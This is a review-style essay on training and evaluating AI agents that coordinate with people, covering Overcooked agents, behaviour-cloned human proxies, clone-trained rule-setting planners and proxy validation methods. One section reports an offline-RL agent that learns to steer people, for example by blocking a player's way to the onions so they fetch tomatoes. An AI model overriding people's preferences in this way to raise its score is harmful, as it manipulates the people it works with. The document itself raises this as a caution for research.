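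Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some private reward makes it part of an equilibrium. This guarantee is weak because a reward of zero for everything satisfies it, since a partner who doesn't care what happens has no reason to change how it plays. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a random search will find the preferences people have. Whether it finds them depends on the designer's list of events. The theorem also doesn't cover people who adapt to their partner during the game.

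The tests are better evidence. The agent scored higher than its rivals when paired with clones, real people and partners that followed hand-written scripts, and its advantage was largest with the scripted partners. The participants also rated it the most helpful.

### A generative model of partners

A single clone covers only part of human play, as does a pool of agents trained to maximise soup. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, mapped recorded human games by style and found that a clone's games fell in only some of the regions that people's games occupied. They propose learning a range of partners from the recordings instead. They drew the map with their own model, so it isn't independent evidence that their method covers more of human play.

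Their model has two parts. An encoder reads a game $\tau$ and summarises a player's style in 16 numbers, $z$. A decoder takes those numbers and the player's history so far, $h_t$, and predicts the next action. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_t \ln p(a_t \mid z, h_t)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

where $q$ is the encoder, $p$ is the decoder and $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ is a standard bell curve in each of the 16 dimensions. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the styles close together around zero, so that a point picked at random there should give a believable player. At the start of each training game, the program draws a new $z$, and the decoder plays that style throughout. The cooperative agent learns by reinforcement learning with a different partner every game.

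Human recordings are too scarce to train such a model well, so Liang and colleagues first trained it on 100,000 games between artificial agents. They then adjusted it using human games and ran those games through the encoder to find their average style, $\bar z$. They drew partners from $\mathcal{N}(\bar z, I)$ instead of $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, which moves the centre of the distribution towards human play but leaves its spread unchanged. If people fall into two distinct styles, the centre may be a style between them that nobody uses.

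The team studied two kitchens. For Carroll and colleagues' kitchen where passing onions across the counter is faster, the team had 15 recorded games. For a new version where players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the pot, it had 38 shorter games. Adjusting a model to so few games can do harm. In an early test with people in the new kitchen, an agent scored 104 points when the team had adjusted only the decoder to human games, and 34 when it had adjusted the encoder as well. A larger $\beta$ later solved most of this problem.

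In the main study, 80 people recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific played 60-second games with nine kinds of agent. The artificial partners came from Fictitious Co-Play and two methods designed to produce more variety, Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) and CoMeDi. MEP rewards a pool of partners for acting in many different ways. CoMeDi searches for partners that score badly with each other, because they probably follow different conventions.

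| Training partners | Human data | Onion kitchen | Onion-or-tomato kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Generative model of that pool | No | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | No | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| Generative model of that pool | No | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP pool | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of that pool | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human games | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
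| Generative model of the MEP pool, shifted towards human games | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Liang and colleagues note that earlier work had found agents trained without human data to be better than those trained with clones. In their study, the result depended on the kitchen. Training directly with the MEP pool beat training with a clone in the onion kitchen (76.2 against 53.5), but the clone was better in the onion-or-tomato kitchen (85.3 against 64.0). The CoMeDi pool for that second kitchen contained no tomato strategies, because a partner making tomato soup and one making onion soup can ruin each other's work in a way that CoMeDi penalises. The generative model of that pool learned none either. A clone trained on even a few dozen games can include a strategy that is missing from thousands of artificial games.

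The last row had the highest score in both kitchens. The paper's text reports improvements of 60% and 43% over the best rivals, but its table shows about 20% over the MEP pool in the onion kitchen and 9% over the clone in the other. The 9% difference isn't significant ($p = .43$).

A better way to see what human data added is to compare the last row with the generative model of the MEP pool, which used none. Human games raised the score by 10 points in the onion kitchen and 5 in the other. Based on the reported standard errors, the first difference is probably real and the second could be chance, but those errors look too small. If a soup is worth 20 points, an average of 26.2 with a standard error of 0.96 requires more than 90 games, but the 80 players seem to have played with each agent about once. The tests may therefore overstate how certain the differences are.

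### Varied kitchens and the 2026 experiments

Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent in many kitchens, and researchers have since tried it. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Jha and colleagues called Cross-Environment Cooperation, which uses ordinary self-play but changes the layout from game to game. A habit such as always using the top pot won't work in a kitchen with one pot on the left, so the agent has to learn something more general. Agents trained this way coordinated with people better than one would expect from self-play.

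Zhang and colleagues combined varied kitchens with varied partners. They trained six partners by self-play across computer-generated kitchens and kept an early, middle and late version of each, for a pool of 18. The final agent trained with this pool across many kitchens. It also had to predict the next state of the game, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's move.

A simpler game shows what varied partners and varied environments each contributed. Two players score if they both go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained with fixed goals failed when the goals moved, even if they had met many partners. Agents trained with Jha and colleagues' method coped with moved goals, but when the partner was also new, they scored only about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' agent. Varied environments didn't stop agents from forming private conventions. The prediction task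 may account for some of the difference, since removing it lowered the agent's scores with unfamiliar artificial partners in Overcooked.

This agent outscored its five rivals with real people in two of the original kitchens. It had never trained in either, while four of the rivals had trained in those exact kitchens. It also adapted to how well its partner played. In one position, it could add the last onion to the upper pot or put the onion in a nearer pot, which would then still need one more. With a capable artificial partner, it usually chose the nearer pot and relied on the partner to finish the job, but with a beginner it tended to complete the upper pot itself.

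The pool of partners used to train this agent wasn't especially varied. It scored 0.30 on a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, compared with 0.43 for CoMeDi. Changing the kitchens seems to have helped more than making the partners as different as possible.

The test with people had no clone-trained rival and used only kitchens that served onion soup. One of them was the onion kitchen from Liang and colleagues' study, where artificial partners had already done better than a clone. The test left out the kitchen where the clone had the advantage. All the partners in Zhang and colleagues' pool wanted to score points, so their agent could have the same trouble with a tomato-lover as the agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play.

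Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, kept the kitchens fixed and changed the agent. One part of it watches the partner and chooses among five or six "skills", and another carries out the chosen skill step by step. Agents of this kind often end up using every skill in the same way. To prevent this, Ahmad and colleagues add a reward of

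$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, z)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $z$ is now the skill and $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ is the average behaviour across skills. The reward is zero if the skill makes no difference to what the agent does, and it grows as the skills become more distinct. The agent trained with 16 artificial partners.

They recruited 30 Mechanical Turk workers, and 24 completed sessions with both this agent and an earlier one that also used skills. The new agent scored higher in all five kitchens, for example 118 against 80 in the cramped one and 35 against 20 in the one where neither cook can deliver alone. They report improvements of 22% to 47%, but the scores in their table work out to 30% to 75%. The table has no error estimates, and they again did not compare the new agent with an agent trained with human clones. The same team's other 2026 method, in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical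 Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, rewards skills that are consistent across similar partners, but they tested it only with artificial partners and human proxies.

So far, the evidence from real people supports varying the partners and kitchens more clearly than it supports training without human data. The most useful next experiment would add clones to the partner pool of an agent that trains across many kitchens, and compare it with the same agent trained without them. This is difficult because people have recorded games in only a few kitchens, and a clone may be useless in the others. Yang, Carroll and Dragan tried to solve this problem by starting their clones from self-play weights.

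Language models have learned about people from text, so they might also serve as human-like training partners in kitchens where nobody has recorded a game. But none of the agents compared here trained with one, so these experiments can't show whether language models could replace recordings. DeepSeek-R1, by now an old model, scored poorly in two-player Hanabi, which is a reason for some caution about using a language model as a partner without further training. Yang, Liu and colleagues' crossing game is more encouraging, since people did well with small networks that had copied a language model's decisions. But that experiment used the language model to design the agent, not to stand in for the people the agent would meet. A proper test would train otherwise identical agents, some with language-model partners and others with clones, then have both groups play with real people.

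### Learning to influence a partner

Cloning and training with a clone both treat people's habits as fixed. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) shows that an agent can learn from recordings how to change those habits, even if nobody in the recordings was trying to change them.

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings, without practice against a clone or in a simulated game. The program estimates how many points each action will eventually lead to, and it can combine what happened in separate games. For example, in one recording a player puts a plate on the counter by mistake, and in another someone picks up a plate because it is close by, then serves a soup. The program can learn from these that leaving a plate next to a partner may get them to serve. It also lowers its estimates for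 actions missing from the recordings, since the recordings don't show what would follow.

For their first experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 25 games between people, then changed the scoring so that a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it. The agent learned to leave a plate beside the person and fetch ingredients. In their example, the person dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. The researchers checked that this tactic didn't appear in the recordings. In tests with ten people, the agent scored higher than both clones and an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play.

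In a second experiment, tomato soups earned double. An agent that also estimated its partner's current strategy learned to block the way to the onions until the person went for tomatoes. Scores were higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weak evidence of influence because the pots start empty. Pairing the agents with a program that always fetched onions was a better check. All the methods scored about the same with this program, so the agent's advantage with people probably came from changing what those people did.

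Hong and colleagues warn that influence of this kind can do harm if the agent has the wrong objective. Their agent stops people from fetching onions because tomatoes earn more, while Yu and colleagues want an agent to help someone who prefers tomatoes even when onions earn more. Both agents maximise the game's score, Yu's by accommodating the person's preference and Hong's by overriding it. A designer who doesn't want the agent to override people's preferences would have to add a penalty for doing so to the reward, because the score alone doesn't include one.

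## Using copied players to design rules for groups

Hong and colleagues' agent changed people's behaviour by leaving plates beside them and blocking their way, but institutions such as tax offices and fisheries boards do it through rules about who gets what. Economists call the search for good rules mechanism design. Researchers can use reinforcement learning to find such rules, with clones replacing people in the training games. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a rule-setting agent on about ten million simulated games.

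The method has three steps:

1. Record people playing a group game under several different rules, and train clones on the recordings.
2. Put the clones into simulated groups, and train an agent to set the rule that best achieves some goal, such as high incomes.
3. Recruit new people, and compare how they do under the agent's rule and under rival rules.

The new recordings can then improve the clones, and the cycle can repeat. The first recordings have to cover several rules, because games played under one rule don't show how people would respond to another.

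### A rule that wins votes

In the 2022 study, four players each received coins every round and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a "referee" divided it among them. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins.

Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the others each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three hand-made rules would divide it as follows:

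| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed ("liberal egalitarian") | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player contributes 5 coins and gets 2.5 back. In the real games, poorer players learned to contribute more under this rule, but rich players did not.

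The clones also voted on the rules. In pilot games, people's votes had depended mostly on how much a rule paid them relative to their starting coins, so each clone tended to vote for the rule that paid it more by this measure. The agent learned to win the clones' votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest of the hand-made rules in simulation. The agent's rule was similar, except that players who contributed less than about half their coins got almost nothing back.

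New groups then played ten rounds under each of two rules and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The agent's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. When the poorer players received only 2 or 4 coins a round, it won 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from 50%. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 per vote. In a separate experiment, 62.4% of voters preferred the agent to these referees.

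To test whether the clones were necessary, the team trained a second agent with simulated players that only maximised their own payoff. Of 736 people, 57.2% preferred the rule from the agent trained with clones. The other agent had learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, perhaps because this could win three votes out of four. With real people, however, the rich players soon stopped contributing and everyone lost out. When all four players started with the same number of coins, the two rules did about equally well, so the clones seem to have helped mainly when players started with unequal amounts.

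### A pool that carries over

In the voting game, players receive new coins every round, however little they contributed before. In the 2025 study by Koster and colleagues, whatever the players fail to return is missing from the next round. The pool starts at 200 units, which is also its maximum. If $e_i$ is the offer to player $i$ and $c_i$ is the amount that player returns, the pool changes from $R_t$ to

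$$R_{t+1} = \min\Big(200,\; R_t - \sum_i e_i + 1.4\sum_i c_i\Big).$$

The game lasted 40 rounds, but the players didn't know this. Their bonus depended on how much they had kept by a randomly chosen round, so they had little reason to wait until the end to act selfishly.

The hand-made rules divide the whole pool by mixing equal and proportional shares:

$$e_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}.$$

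With $w = 1$, every player receives the same amount. With $w = 0$, a player who provided half of the last round's returns receives half of the pool. The "mixed" rule sets $w = 0.5$.

Koster and colleagues trained their clones on 537 games. People had played 303 of them under random offers or hand-made rules with various values of $w$, and 234 under an early version of the agent. (The paper's more detailed breakdown adds up to 573, probably because it counts 36 games with random offers twice.) In each round, a clone received the four offers, the four amounts returned in the previous round and the size of the pool. A recurrent memory let it also use earlier rounds. To choose how much to return, the program divided the offer into equal bands, took the most probable band and picked a random amount within it.

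The social planner trained only with these clones, and its reward was the total amount that the players kept. It could hold back part of the pool. The team then tested it with 640 new people in 160 groups, 40 for each of four rules. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all players end up with the same amount and 0.75 when one player in a group of four has everything.

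| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players still receiving offers | Approximate Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Social planner | 65% | 36% | 0.2 |

Players under the planner kept about 150% more in total than those under the proportional rule, the best of the hand-made rules. Inequality was low under equal shares, but the pool usually ran out and left everyone with little.

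The proportional rule tended to exclude players permanently. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, and so had nothing to return after that. Players could return only whole units, so anyone offered less than 1 had to keep it and was excluded in the same way. In most of the games that lasted, only the remaining players shared the pool.

The planner had a large advantage over the mixed rule in money but a much smaller one in keeping people involved. Its 36% corresponds to about 14 of 40 games, compared with 12 for the mixed rule, and the average number of players receiving offers did not differ significantly between the two.

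### A simple version of the planner's rule

The planner shared the pool more equally when the pool was full and favoured players who returned a lot when it was low. It often stopped making offers to players who returned little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. Koster and colleagues confirmed the role of the pool by changing the pool size given to the planner as input. When this figure was 90% below the true size, the planner's offers became about as unequal as those of the proportional rule.

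They then wrote a simple rule that behaves in a similar way, by making $w$ depend on the pool:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}.$$

They chose the exponent 22 because it gave the highest total income with the clones. Such a large exponent makes the rule nearly proportional unless the pool is almost full. A player who returned nothing in the previous round would receive these offers:

| Pool | Weight on equal shares ($w$) | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
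|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Suppose the pool is full and each player receives 50. One returns nothing and the other three return 72%. The pool drops to 151, and the free rider's next offer is close to zero. If the others now return 90% of what they receive, the pool recovers to about 190, and the free rider is offered about 16 and can take part again. But if they keep returning 72%, the pool grows by less than 1% a round and takes about 35 rounds to refill. The rule can therefore restore the free rider's offers quickly only if the other players respond to larger offers by returning a larger share.

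In a second experiment with new players, the simple rule and the planner did not differ significantly in total income, and both beat the proportional rule. The simple rule also produced less inequality than either of the other two.

The team next trained new clones on 990 games, including games under the planner and the simple rule, and used the clones to train a second planner. With 80 groups per rule, people earned more in total under this planner than under the simple rule ($p < .05$), but the earnings were less equal. People still preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again.

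Part of this preference may come from the instructions. Players under the simple rule read that everybody would receive flowers (the game's name for the units) when the field was full, and that otherwise players who reinvested most would receive more. Players under the planner read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, a description Koster and colleagues deliberately kept vague. A fairer comparison would tell players how the planner usually acts, for example that its exclusions are short.

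Players might also have learned to exploit the planner if given more time, so in a fourth experiment 80 groups played three games in a row under either the second planner or the proportional rule. Total income rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule, even though the instructions for that rule explained how much everyone could keep without shrinking the pool.

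### How a small error changes the forecast

The success of this approach depends on how accurately the clones reproduce people's generosity. Suppose a rule shares out the whole pool equally, and everyone returns a fraction $q$ of their offer. Each round multiplies the pool by $1.4q$, up to the maximum of 200. The pool holds steady if

$$1.4q = 1, \quad\text{or}\quad q = \frac{1}{1.4} \approx 71.4\%.$$

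Below that, the pool after $t$ rounds is $200(1.4q)^t$.

| Share returned | Pool after 40 rounds | Total kept by the players |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 200 | 1,840 |
| 72% | 200 | 2,240 |
| 70% | 89 | 1,663 |
| 67% | 15 | 982 |
| 65% | 5 | 760 |

If clones return 72% but people return 67%, a simulation with the clones predicts a full pool, but the real pool falls to about 15 units and people keep less than half of the predicted total. The first few rounds would not reveal the problem, because the people have a higher total income than the clones until the seventh round. The error does much less damage if people return 77%, because the pool stays full and they keep 18% less than predicted.

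The instructions in the fourth experiment said that the field would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer, but that figure was rounded up. Keeping exactly 29% would multiply the pool by 0.994 each round, reducing it to 157 after 40 rounds.

The clones choose their returns in coarse steps. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024, preprint) describes clones that divide each offer into ten bands, each covering 10% of the offer. A clone that always picks the band from 70% to 80% returns 75% on average, which keeps the pool full. A clone that always picks the band below returns 65% on average, and the pool nearly runs out. A group can still average something in between if its members choose different bands or change bands over time.

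A rule that adjusts to the size of the pool can't help if every player returns 67% of whatever they receive. Proportional shares would then be equal, and holding back part of the pool would only slow its decline. A better rule helps because players differ and respond to what they are offered, so the clones have to reproduce these differences and responses as well as the average return.

### Choosing clones and meeting new offers

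Koster and colleagues selected their clones in a way that could make a good rule look more effective in simulation than it would be with people. They saved versions at different stages of training and picked four that earned a high total income under the hand-made rules but a low one under random offers, which favours clones that respond strongly to the rule. By comparison, for the 2022 voting game, the team adjusted the clones' design to predict the contributions of 384 people whose games were not in the training data.

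The team selected both the planner and the exponent of the simple rule for high income with the clones. When a researcher tries many candidates on the same clones and keeps the highest scorer, part of its score may come from the clones' errors, and only games with new people can show how much.

The clones also face offers that nobody in the recordings received, because the planner can divide the pool in any way. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the clones have to generalise to these offers. The recordings made with random offers and with the early planner help, since they cover more situations than the hand-made rules would produce. Retraining on 990 games helps further, because those recordings show how people respond to a successful planner.

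*HCMD-zero* (2022) makes this retraining part of the method. It records people playing under the current rule, refits the clones, and improves the rule by having two rule-setters compete for the clones' approval, repeating these steps until the rule stops improving. The clones keep learning from offers close to those the latest rule makes, but each repetition requires new participants.

The best answer to these concerns is that the clones' forecasts matched the results. In the first experiment, the clones' games overlapped closely with those of new people in total income, inequality, the number of active players and how long the pool lasted. Before the second experiment, the clones predicted that the simple rule would do about as well as the planner, even though they had no data from games under that rule. An error as large as the gap between 72% and 67% would probably have been visible in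 these comparisons.

However, the simple rule only mixes equal and proportional shares, and the clones had already been exposed to both. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for a rule that works in a completely different way. Some of the simulations also go well beyond the recordings. The clones predicted that games would last an average of 271 rounds under the planner, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under equal shares, but the people they copied had played only 40 rounds. Other simulations changed the growth rate and the size of the pool, and Koster and colleagues warn in their preprint that these results depend on how well the clones generalise.

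A fixed clone may also miss loopholes. In *The AI Economist*, a planner sets taxes for self-interested simulated workers who keep learning while the taxes change. This makes training unstable, but the workers also learned to reduce their taxes by moving income from one year to another, as Tacchetti and colleagues describe. A clone would do this only if it had learned something similar from the recordings. In the fourth experiment, people didn't learn to exploit the planner over three games, which is reassuring, but a real tax system gives people years to look for loopholes. Researchers could use clones to estimate how people will react at first, then add learning agents to search for weaknesses.

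### Changing who plays with whom

A planner can also influence cooperation by changing people's connections. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) studied groups of 16 people linked in a network. In each of 15 rounds, players chose to cooperate with all their neighbours or none. Cooperating cost a player 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.1. The planner then suggested links to make or break, which the players could refuse.

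McKee and colleagues used the same three steps, but with much simpler simulated players. After the first round, simulated player $i$ cooperates with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_s + \beta_2 x_n + \beta_3 x_r + \theta_i)}},$$

where $x_s$ is the number of neighbours, $x_n$ is how many of them cooperated, $x_r$ is the fraction that did, and $\theta_i$ is how cooperative this player tends to be. The researchers estimated the numbers in the formula from human games without the planner. Another four probabilities determined whether a player accepted a suggestion, depending on whether it was to make or break a link and whether the neighbour in question had cooperated.

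About 70% of people cooperated in the first round. By the last round, cooperation had fallen to 42.8% in groups whose links never changed, 57.0% in groups given random suggestions, and 61.2% in groups under a rule that separated cooperators from the rest. With the planner, it rose to 77.7%. The planner linked cooperators to each other and moved uncooperative players into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. Early in the game, it also suggested many new links between cooperators and uncooperative players.

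As in the shared-pool study, a simple version of the planner's strategy did as well as the planner itself. McKee and colleagues also tested a version that created about as many links but ignored who had cooperated. Cooperation declined under that version, so having more links can't explain the planner's success.

Cooperation rose under the planner even though uncooperative players still earned at least as much as cooperative ones. A planner trained with players who only maximise their own payoff would have been unlikely to learn this strategy. It could be learned here because the simulated players' cooperation depended on what their neighbours did, as people's seems to. This suggests that simulated players with a few well-chosen parameters can be enough for designing a rule, at least when the choice is between cooperating and not cooperating. A recurrent clone is more useful in the shared-pool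 game, where people choose amounts and react to several rounds of offers.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) combines the two problems. Each member of its network is also a local pool of resources, and the planner allocates resources but doesn't decide what the members do with them. One part of the network can then run short while other parts have plenty, which can't happen when four people share one pool.

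### Who took part

The shared-pool study used data from 4,952 people from the UK and the USA, whom Koster and colleagues recruited through Prolific. They collected no demographic data. They say they don't know whether the results hold for people elsewhere, or whether the planner works better for some ages or genders than for others. They also left out the roughly 10% of games in which somebody dropped out.

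People differ in how much they return. If a new group returned slightly less than the recorded players, its pool could shrink even though the clones predicted it would last. Since the dataset doesn't include players' ages or genders, other researchers can't use it to check which groups of players are close to the break-even point.

The game also limits what the results can show. The planner decides how much to offer and people decide how much to give back, whereas with most real shared resources, such as a fishery, people decide how much to take. Koster and colleagues add that success in a simplified game doesn't guarantee that the same principles would work in more complex settings.

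The 1,392 participants in McKee and colleagues' study had an average age of 36.7, and 44.9% were female and 52.6% male. To play, people had to answer three questions about the rules correctly, and about a quarter of those who took the test failed. This excluded people who found the game confusing, although a rule for a real community would have to work for them too.

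## Testing whether the copy plays like people

Koster and colleagues had good reason to trust their clones, because new groups of people played the same games and got similar results. Recruiting new groups is slow and costly, so researchers usually start with cheaper tests. A clone can pass several of these tests and still play differently from people in ways that matter to a partner or a group.

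### Predicting single actions

The simplest test measures how often the clone's most probable action matches the person's in recorded games it did not train on. Dizdarević and colleagues report an accuracy of 63% for their two-player Hanabi proxies and 43% or 44% for the three-player ones. A Hanabi position often allows several reasonable moves, so even a good proxy can often miss the exact move. In two-player games, the person's move was one of the proxy's two most probable 82% of the time.

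Higher accuracy does not guarantee better play. The plain clones that Dizdarević and colleagues started from predicted people's two-player moves slightly better than the finished proxies did (66% and 71%). But when these clones played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11% and 18% of two-player games, and in 66% and 76% of three-player games. The finished proxies, which were also trained with reinforcement learning, scored zero in less than 0.4% of games. Accuracy is measured only on positions that people reached, and a clone that has made an odd move soon ends up in positions that people didn't reach.

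Accuracy can also stay high when a clone lacks a rare action that holds a group together. Suppose four people share a fishery and all limit their catch. Each round, there is a 5% chance that a bad season breaks the arrangement, and then everybody overfishes. Each player then has a 5% chance per round of offering a truce by limiting their catch first. One offer restores the arrangement, so a broken group recovers with probability $1 - 0.95^4 \approx 18.5\%$ per round. Now suppose a clone behaves the same way, except that its chance of offering a truce is only 0.1% per round.

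| | People | Clones |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a broken group recovers in a given round | 18.5% | 0.4% |
| Groups cooperating after 40 rounds | 79% | 17% |

The clone mispredicts only the truces, which are about 1% of people's decisions, so it is 99% accurate. A perfect copy would also be 99% accurate, because a truce is never its most probable action either. Cross-entropy distinguishes the clone from a perfect copy, but only by about 0.03 per decision, which would be easy to dismiss as noise.

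### Comparing whole games

Letting the clones play entire games would expose the problem in the fishery. The researcher compares these games with human games by total scores, how often groups collapse, or how often players help each other.

Dizdarević and colleagues compared two habits in this way, using 50,000 games that the proxies played with themselves. The first is how much players know about the cards they play, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (colour and number). People averaged 0.44 in two-player games, and the proxies averaged 0.43 and 0.44. The second is how often players give a hint when they can. People did so 47% of the time, and the proxies did so 45% and 48% of the time.

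Averages like these can match even when a proxy plays differently from people. A proxy that hints too often early in the game and too rarely later could still give the right total number of hints. The human games also have to be representative. The archive seems to contain no games with a score of zero, so proxies that almost never lose resemble the archive more than they resemble the site's players.

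Dizdarević and colleagues also paired their proxies with the plain clones. These teams tended either to play very well or to fail completely, and the researchers take the successes as evidence that the proxies kept the clones' conventions during reinforcement learning. That seems right, but because each proxy began as a copy of one of those clones, the test can't show that the clones had learned the conventions correctly from people.

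### Hand-written situations

Some situations are too rare to affect an average but still important to a partner. Knott and colleagues borrowed a solution from software engineering, where programmers write "unit tests" for unusual inputs. They placed players in specific Overcooked positions and checked whether they did something sensible within a time limit. The tests fall into three groups:

- **Unusual kitchens.** A finished soup is sitting on a counter, or the player is holding something useless.
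- **Unusual partners.** The partner insists on delivering a soup and needs the player to step aside.
- **Partners that require memory.** The partner has stopped moving or acts at random, so the player has to take over its work.

The researchers wrote several versions of each situation because trained agents can react to irrelevant details, such as an extra plate. They ran each test 50 times. They also played with trained agents to look for new ways to make them fail.

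The two kinds of human model differed greatly in the tests. One was a clone trained on part of the 28 to 31 games the researchers recorded in each kitchen. The other was a planning program that picks a task and walks towards it, with settings for human failings such as pausing to think. The researchers fitted those settings to the recordings.

| Human model | Unusual kitchens passed | Unusual partners passed | Memory tests passed | Average game score |
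|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planning program | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The game scores differ by only 8%, so a researcher who looked only at scores would have considered the models nearly equivalent. Knott and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they trained cooperative agents. Starting training games from positions in human recordings made the agents pass more tests, but their average score stayed the same or fell.

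The tests measure whether a player is sensible, not whether it plays like a human. Real people sometimes overlook a soup on the counter, and a faithful clone should overlook it about as often. To test whether a clone plays like people, researchers would have to put people in the same situations and compare the pass rates. Knott and colleagues also discarded situations in which the right move was debatable. Players rely most on conventions in those situations, so the tests are better at detecting incompetence than a wrong convention.

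### Sessions with new people

The most convincing test is to have new people play with the clone and with each other, then compare the games. Dizdarević and colleagues call this the "ultimate validation" of their proxies and leave it for future work.

Even these sessions can miss rare failures. If a clone does something disastrous in 1% of games, there is a 48% chance that it won't happen in any of 73 games ($0.99^{73}$). It would happen about 100 times a day on a service that hosts 10,000 daily games. Differences between people also add a lot of noise. Knott and colleagues first tried testing their agents with real partners and found that they would need huge samples to learn much. Hand-written situations can cover rare cases on purpose, and human sessions can include behaviour that no designer thought of, so the two complement each other.

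### The held-out proxy

Most Overcooked studies test agents, not clones, and use a clone as the measuring instrument. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the recorded human games in each kitchen, with about 70% for training and 30% for testing.
2. If the method needs human data, train the agent with the larger part.
3. Fit a second clone to the smaller part, and never use it in training.
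4. Have every agent play with this second clone, and rank the agents by score.

The split prevents an agent from getting a high score by learning the quirks of one clone, but the second clone learns from very few people. Zhang and colleagues used recordings that Carroll and colleagues had released, and the test part contains five games for each of four kitchens and three for the fifth. With two players per game, the second clone for the fifth kitchen learns from at most six people. If one person in five has a certain habit, such as always walking the long way round, there is a 26% chance that none of six people has it ($0.8^6$) and an 11% chance that none of ten does.

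More recordings would solve that problem, but they would not reveal a bias in recruitment. Suppose a share $r$ of the recruits are quick players and the rest are slow, while the target population has a share $q$ of quick players. An agent scores $S_{\text{quick}}$ with the first kind and $S_{\text{slow}}$ with the second. Even if the proxies reproduce the recruits perfectly, the agent's average score with them differs from its average with the target population by

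$$(r - q)\,(S_{\text{quick}} - S_{\text{slow}}).$$

A random split gives both parts the same $r$ on average. The practice clone and the test clone therefore agree with each other however far $r$ is from $q$. The error can even reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| | With quick players | With slow players | Recruits (90% quick) | Target population (50% quick) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 200 | 60 | 186 | 130 |
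| Agent B | 160 | 140 | 158 | 150 |

Agent A scores 28 points higher than agent B on the proxy test, but agent B would be better for the people who will use it. Testing new people from the same site would lead to the same mistake, since they would also be 90% quick. Only players from outside the original pool can reveal the difference. Zhang and colleagues' test with people was a partial check of this kind, because their 73 participants came from Prolific and the recorded players came from Mechanical Turk. The participants were aged 19 to 72, but half were younger than about 29, and all were willing to play an online game for pay.

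### The Hanabi challenge

Human proxies can also serve as a common standard for a whole field, which is why Dizdarević and colleagues set up the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. Entrants register their experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies. The proxies run on the organisers' server, so entrants can't inspect or practise with them, and the server hides whatever a real player wouldn't see. A public leaderboard lists each agent's mean and median score. In an optional second part, the agent predicts people's moves in unseen games.

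Dizdarević and colleagues give three main reasons for using proxies. Playing with people is expensive. Other researchers can't reproduce the sessions, whereas a proxy can play thousands of games under the same conditions. And earlier teams often used private data and private proxies, so nobody could compare their agents fairly. They also stress that a fixed proxy can still respond to its partner. Its network has a memory, so after an unexpected move its play can adjust to a partner who may follow other conventions.

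The two-player results show how different it is to play well with people and to predict what they do:

| Agent | Average score with the proxies | Loss when predicting people's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, without human data | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Agent trained with a clone | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Plain clone of the released games | 2.12 | 0.86 |

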